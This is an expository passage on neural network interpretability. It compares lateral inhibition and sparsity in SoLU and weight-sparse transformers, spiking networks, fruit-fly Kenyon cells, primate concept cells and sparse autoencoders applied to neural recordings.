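Training an SAE leaves the language model's neurons unchanged, whereas lateral inhibition in a spiking network affects the network's neurons as they learn. If inhibition gave each neuron one clear meaning, researchers could read the features directly from the neurons, without an SAE. Anthropic tried a similar approach in 2022 in non-spiking language models.

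### Softmax Linear Units

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, where tokens exchange information, and MLP layers, where the network processes each token separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the MLP layers. Normally an MLP neuron multiplies its input by a number, roughly between 0 and 1, that depends on that input alone. Elhage and colleagues made this number depend on the whole layer, using a function called the softmax:

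SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

In SoLU, raising one neuron's input increases the sum in the softmax's denominator, which weakens the outputs of all the other neurons. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) give outputs of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 80 to 1. Elhage and colleagues describe this as lateral inhibition. In Nessler and colleagues' spiking network, the same softmax fraction gives the probability that the next spike comes from neuron i. SoLU therefore inhibits neurons as a soft winner-take-all circuit does, regardless of how much their features overlap.

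Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and a feature could give either one neuron an input of 2 or four neurons an input of 1 each. Both input vectors have a length of 2, but after SoLU the first has a length of 1.03 and the second only 0.37. Spreading a feature across neurons makes it much weaker, so training should tend to give important features neurons of their own.

With SoLU alone, however, a language model performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and larger models lost more performance, as expected if ordinary models rely on superposition. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization after SoLU, which subtracts the layer's average activity from every neuron and divides the result by the standard deviation. With this addition, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

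### The blinded ratings

To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, members of the team rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes. They did not know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

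In models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters found a rule for about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent. This last difference is about five neurons out of 60 and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognize, but they don't know why the benefit shrank.

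A 16-layer model that had the extra layer normalization but not SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model on interpretability, so competition through the softmax probably explains only part of the improvement.

Some neurons were very specific. Three responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and another responded to numbers only when they counted people. In a one-layer model, the team could also check a neuron's meaning against its direct effect on the output. A neuron that responded to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, made similar strings more likely to come next. This is better evidence than the ratings because it covers what the neuron does as well as what activates it.

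### What layer normalization lets through

Layer normalization restored performance partly by undoing the penalty on spread-out features. Its output doesn't change when every neuron's activity shrinks by the same factor. In the eight-neuron example, the normalized output therefore has a length of about 2.8 whether the feature uses one neuron or four. The spread-out feature stays weak only if something else strongly activates a neuron. If a fifth neuron has an input of 4, it outputs about 3.2, while the four neurons that share the feature output about 0.04 each.

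Elhage and colleagues suspected that this loophole let superposed features through as weak activations. One of them tested the idea on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization than before. The test was informal because he did not sort the examples blind, but the effect was large.

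The normalization also complicates the case for inhibition. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the softmax's denominator cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x exp(x))

Here LN stands for layer normalization, and each neuron on the right-hand side multiplies its own input by its own exponential. Removing the inhibitory denominator from a trained SoLU model would therefore leave its output unchanged, but would change the activations the raters saw. The neurons still compete to some extent, because layer normalization divides them all by a shared quantity. But the experiment can't separate the effect of lateral inhibition from that of the exponential, which exaggerates differences between neurons even without inhibition.

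In a later note, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their ratings. A neuron's strongest examples show whether it has one meaning when it is very active, and they had hoped this would predict its behaviour at other times. Further experiments made them doubt it, especially for networks designed to have clear strong activations, which include networks with strong competition. A spiking threshold might solve part of the problem by silencing weak responses entirely, but a network could still use occasional single spikes to carry other meanings.

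### Sparse connections instead of competition

Anthropic's researchers went on to develop SAEs, and most of the field followed. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI took up the idea of building an interpretable network again, using sparse connections instead of strong competition. They included Leo Gao, who had led the earlier study of TopK SAEs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, the team kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

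A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with many others. Gao and colleagues measured the benefit on 20 simple tasks they made up, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

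The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long enough list would dilute this average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

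These transformers also have some competition between activations, since they keep only the largest quarter at each point. This helped a little, but making the activations much sparser worsened the trade-off between performance and simple circuits. Sparse weights also allowed more units to be active before their meanings started to mix. The sparse weights therefore seem to have mattered more than the competition.

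Even so, in the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread across several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a much wider network might fix this, because their models had layers thousands of units wide, while SAEs can have millions of latents. But the sparse models already need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so they are unlikely to replace the largest language models.

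To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two at each layer with an encoder and a decoder. They note that each encoder-decoder pair is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Explaining an already trained model therefore still requires a separate read-out.

A 2026 follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses a language model to test whether individual weights make sense across all the training data, not only on one task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. If that result holds, researchers may not need special training or an SAE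 to find a small circuit. But a neuron in such a circuit can still serve unrelated functions in other texts.

### What deep spiking networks measure

Recent deep spiking networks use lateral inhibition mainly to improve accuracy or keep training stable. *SpiLiFormer* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds it to the attention layers of a spiking transformer that classifies images. In the early layers, each part of the image gets an excitatory score and an inhibitory score, both spike counts. The network subtracts the inhibitory score from the excitatory one and passes the result through a spiking neuron. If that neuron does not fire, the network ignores that part of the image.

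This inhibition acts on places in the image and doesn't make neurons that represent different features compete. The inhibitory score is a second learned signal, which need not come from the active neighbours. The inhibition seems to help with classification: on CIFAR-10, the full model was 96.63 per cent accurate, compared with 96.32 per cent without the inhibition in its early layers and 96.01 per cent without a related feedback mechanism in its later ones. Zheng and colleagues also tested the model on images altered to fool it, and used heatmaps to show that it relied less on the background. A heatmap can show that the network relied on the part of an image containing a dog, but not whether any neuron represents dogs, or whether the same neuron also responds to cars.

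*Training Deep Normalization-Free Spiking Neural Networks with Lateral Inhibition* uses inhibition to replace batch normalization, a standard technique for keeping a layer's activity in a suitable range. The inhibitory neurons receive input from the previous layer, so an active neuron doesn't suppress others in its layer, as it would in LCA or SAILnet. At the start of training, every excitatory neuron also receives the same inhibition, which can adjust overall activity but can't make particular neurons compete over a feature.

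The network reached 92.05 per cent on CIFAR-10, while the same architecture with batch normalization reached 95.37 per cent. During training, the inputs in some layers split into two groups, which the paper interprets as activated and suppressed neurons. That is a step towards sparse activity, but it is little evidence of what the neurons represent. The main experiments in both studies measure performance and overall behaviour, so they don't show whether inhibition gives neurons clearer meanings.

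### Blocking inhibition in the fruit fly

Brains offer better evidence about what inhibition does in a network of real spiking neurons. In the fruit fly, Kenyon cells store memories of smells. Each odour activates only about 5 to 10 per cent of them, and those fire only a few spikes. On each side of the brain, the Kenyon cells excite a single large neuron, the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron, which inhibits them in return.

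In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) gave some flies a heat-sensitive protein that stops the APL neuron from releasing its transmitter at 32 °C. They measured the Kenyon cells' responses to seven odours. With the APL neuron blocked, each odour activated more Kenyon cells, and the response patterns for different odours became more alike.

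The team also tested whether this affected learning. They paired one odour with electric shocks and later measured whether flies avoided it in favour of a second odour. In the hard version, both odours were mixtures of the same two chemicals, one in a ratio of 4 to 1 and the other 1 to 4. In the easy version, the second odour was very different. The genetic method reached the APL neurons only in some flies, at random, so Lin and colleagues dissected each of the 694 flies afterwards to see which group it belonged to.

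Flies with both APL neurons blocked were worse at telling the two mixtures apart, but did as well as the others on the easy task. At 21 °C, when the protein has no effect, the groups performed alike on both tasks. Inhibition therefore helped when the odours would otherwise have activated similar sets of cells, but wasn't necessary for learning in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the APL neuron could affect memory in some other way, but their explanation is the most plausible, since the easy task was unaffected.

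A milder treatment that only reduced the APL neuron's supply of transmitter did not change how sparse the code was. Earlier studies had found that the same treatment could improve learning. More inhibition is evidently not always better, and the circuit can lose some inhibition without harm.

One role of the APL neuron is to control the overall level of activity. *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* (Prisco, Deimel and colleagues, 2021) studied this role in the region where Kenyon cells receive their input. Lin and colleagues had concluded that every Kenyon cell inhibits all the others through the APL neuron, but *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* later found that this inhibition is stronger between nearby cells than between distant ones.

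None of this gives a Kenyon cell a meaning that a person could name. If each odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the cells, the average cell responds to 5 to 10 of every hundred odours, and these need not have anything in common. The fly learns by changing the output connections of whichever cells are active when a shock arrives. This works as long as different odours activate different sets of cells.

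### Concept cells and mixed selectivity

Some neurons in the human brain seem to represent things that people can name. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One neuron responded to various photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells, and they are probably the closest thing in the brain to a monosemantic SAE latent.

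These cells may be less specific than they appear, because a recording session has time for only about a hundred pictures. In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated from such recordings that a typical cell responds to roughly half a per cent of all the things a person knows, or about 50 things for someone who can recognize 10,000. Some of them may be related. For example, a neuron that had responded to Jennifer Aniston later also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

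Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, often respond to combinations of things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and then either recognize the sequence or reproduce it. Many neurons responded to combinations such as a particular picture in only one of the two tasks. These responses were more varied when the monkeys answered correctly than when they made mistakes, which suggests that the variety helped them.

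A simple example shows how it can help. Suppose an animal should press a lever if exactly one of two things is true: the picture shows a cat, or the task is to reproduce the sequence. No weighted sum of a "cat" neuron and a "reproduce" neuron can give the right answer in all four cases. With a third neuron that fires only when both are true, the sum

cat + reproduce − 2 × both

is 1 when the animal should press the lever and 0 otherwise. Giving every neuron one simple meaning would make this decision harder for the next layer of cells, although it would make the neurons easier for a researcher to label.

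### Why inhibition allows many meanings

The region with concept cells and the region with so much mixed selectivity both contain plenty of inhibitory neurons, so inhibition alone can't explain the difference. Inhibition that scales a whole layer's activity up or down doesn't change which inputs each neuron responds to most. Competitive inhibition has a larger effect, but it mainly makes two neurons less likely to respond to the same input, and one neuron can still respond to two unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars can win the competition for each on separate occasions.

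Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 2,000 concepts, one at a time, and each concept activates its own randomly chosen set of five neurons. There are about 75 million possible sets, so every concept can easily have a different one. If the concepts are equally common, each neuron is active about 5 per cent of the time and the average correlation between two neurons is about −0.01. By the usual measures, this code is sparse both across neurons and over time, and almost perfectly decorrelated, but the average neuron still helps represent 100 different concepts.

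Inhibition and homeostasis would have almost nothing to correct in this layer of 100 neurons. An SAE with 2,000 latents could in principle give each concept its own latent, with each latent representing a set of five neurons. Inhibition can only redistribute responses among the existing neurons. A spiking network could have one neuron for each concept, but for a language model that might require millions of neurons in every layer.

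### Sparse autoencoders for neural recordings

Neuroscientists now use SAEs, although the brains they study are full of inhibition. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The recordings measure calcium levels, which rise in a neuron when it fires. POYO+ uses them to predict what a mouse was looking at or how fast it was running, but the model's own units are hard to interpret.

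A probe can test only for properties that researchers already have in mind, such as the angle of a stripe. To break the transformer's activity into separate features without choosing them in advance, Freeman and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 192 latents on a 64-dimensional layer of the transformer. They tested it with moving stripes in eight directions and at five speeds of flicker. The typical latent responded to 40 per cent of the 40 combinations, and the typical transformer unit to 90 per cent.

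Passing the activity through the SAE lowered the accuracy for direction and flicker speed from about 45 per cent to just above 40. Some latents also responded selectively to recordings from one of two genetically distinct types of inhibitory neuron, although nobody had trained POYO+ to tell these types apart. When Freeman and colleagues switched off the latents associated with a property, the transformer became worse at processing it, so the transformer was using the information in those latents.

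These latents are still far from monosemantic, because a latent that responds to 40 per cent of the combinations responds to 16 different stimuli. They also describe a transformer's summary of the recordings, which may group the activity differently from the brain. To find out whether inhibition had already separated the features in the cortex, researchers would have to train an SAE directly on the recorded neurons and compare its latents with those neurons.
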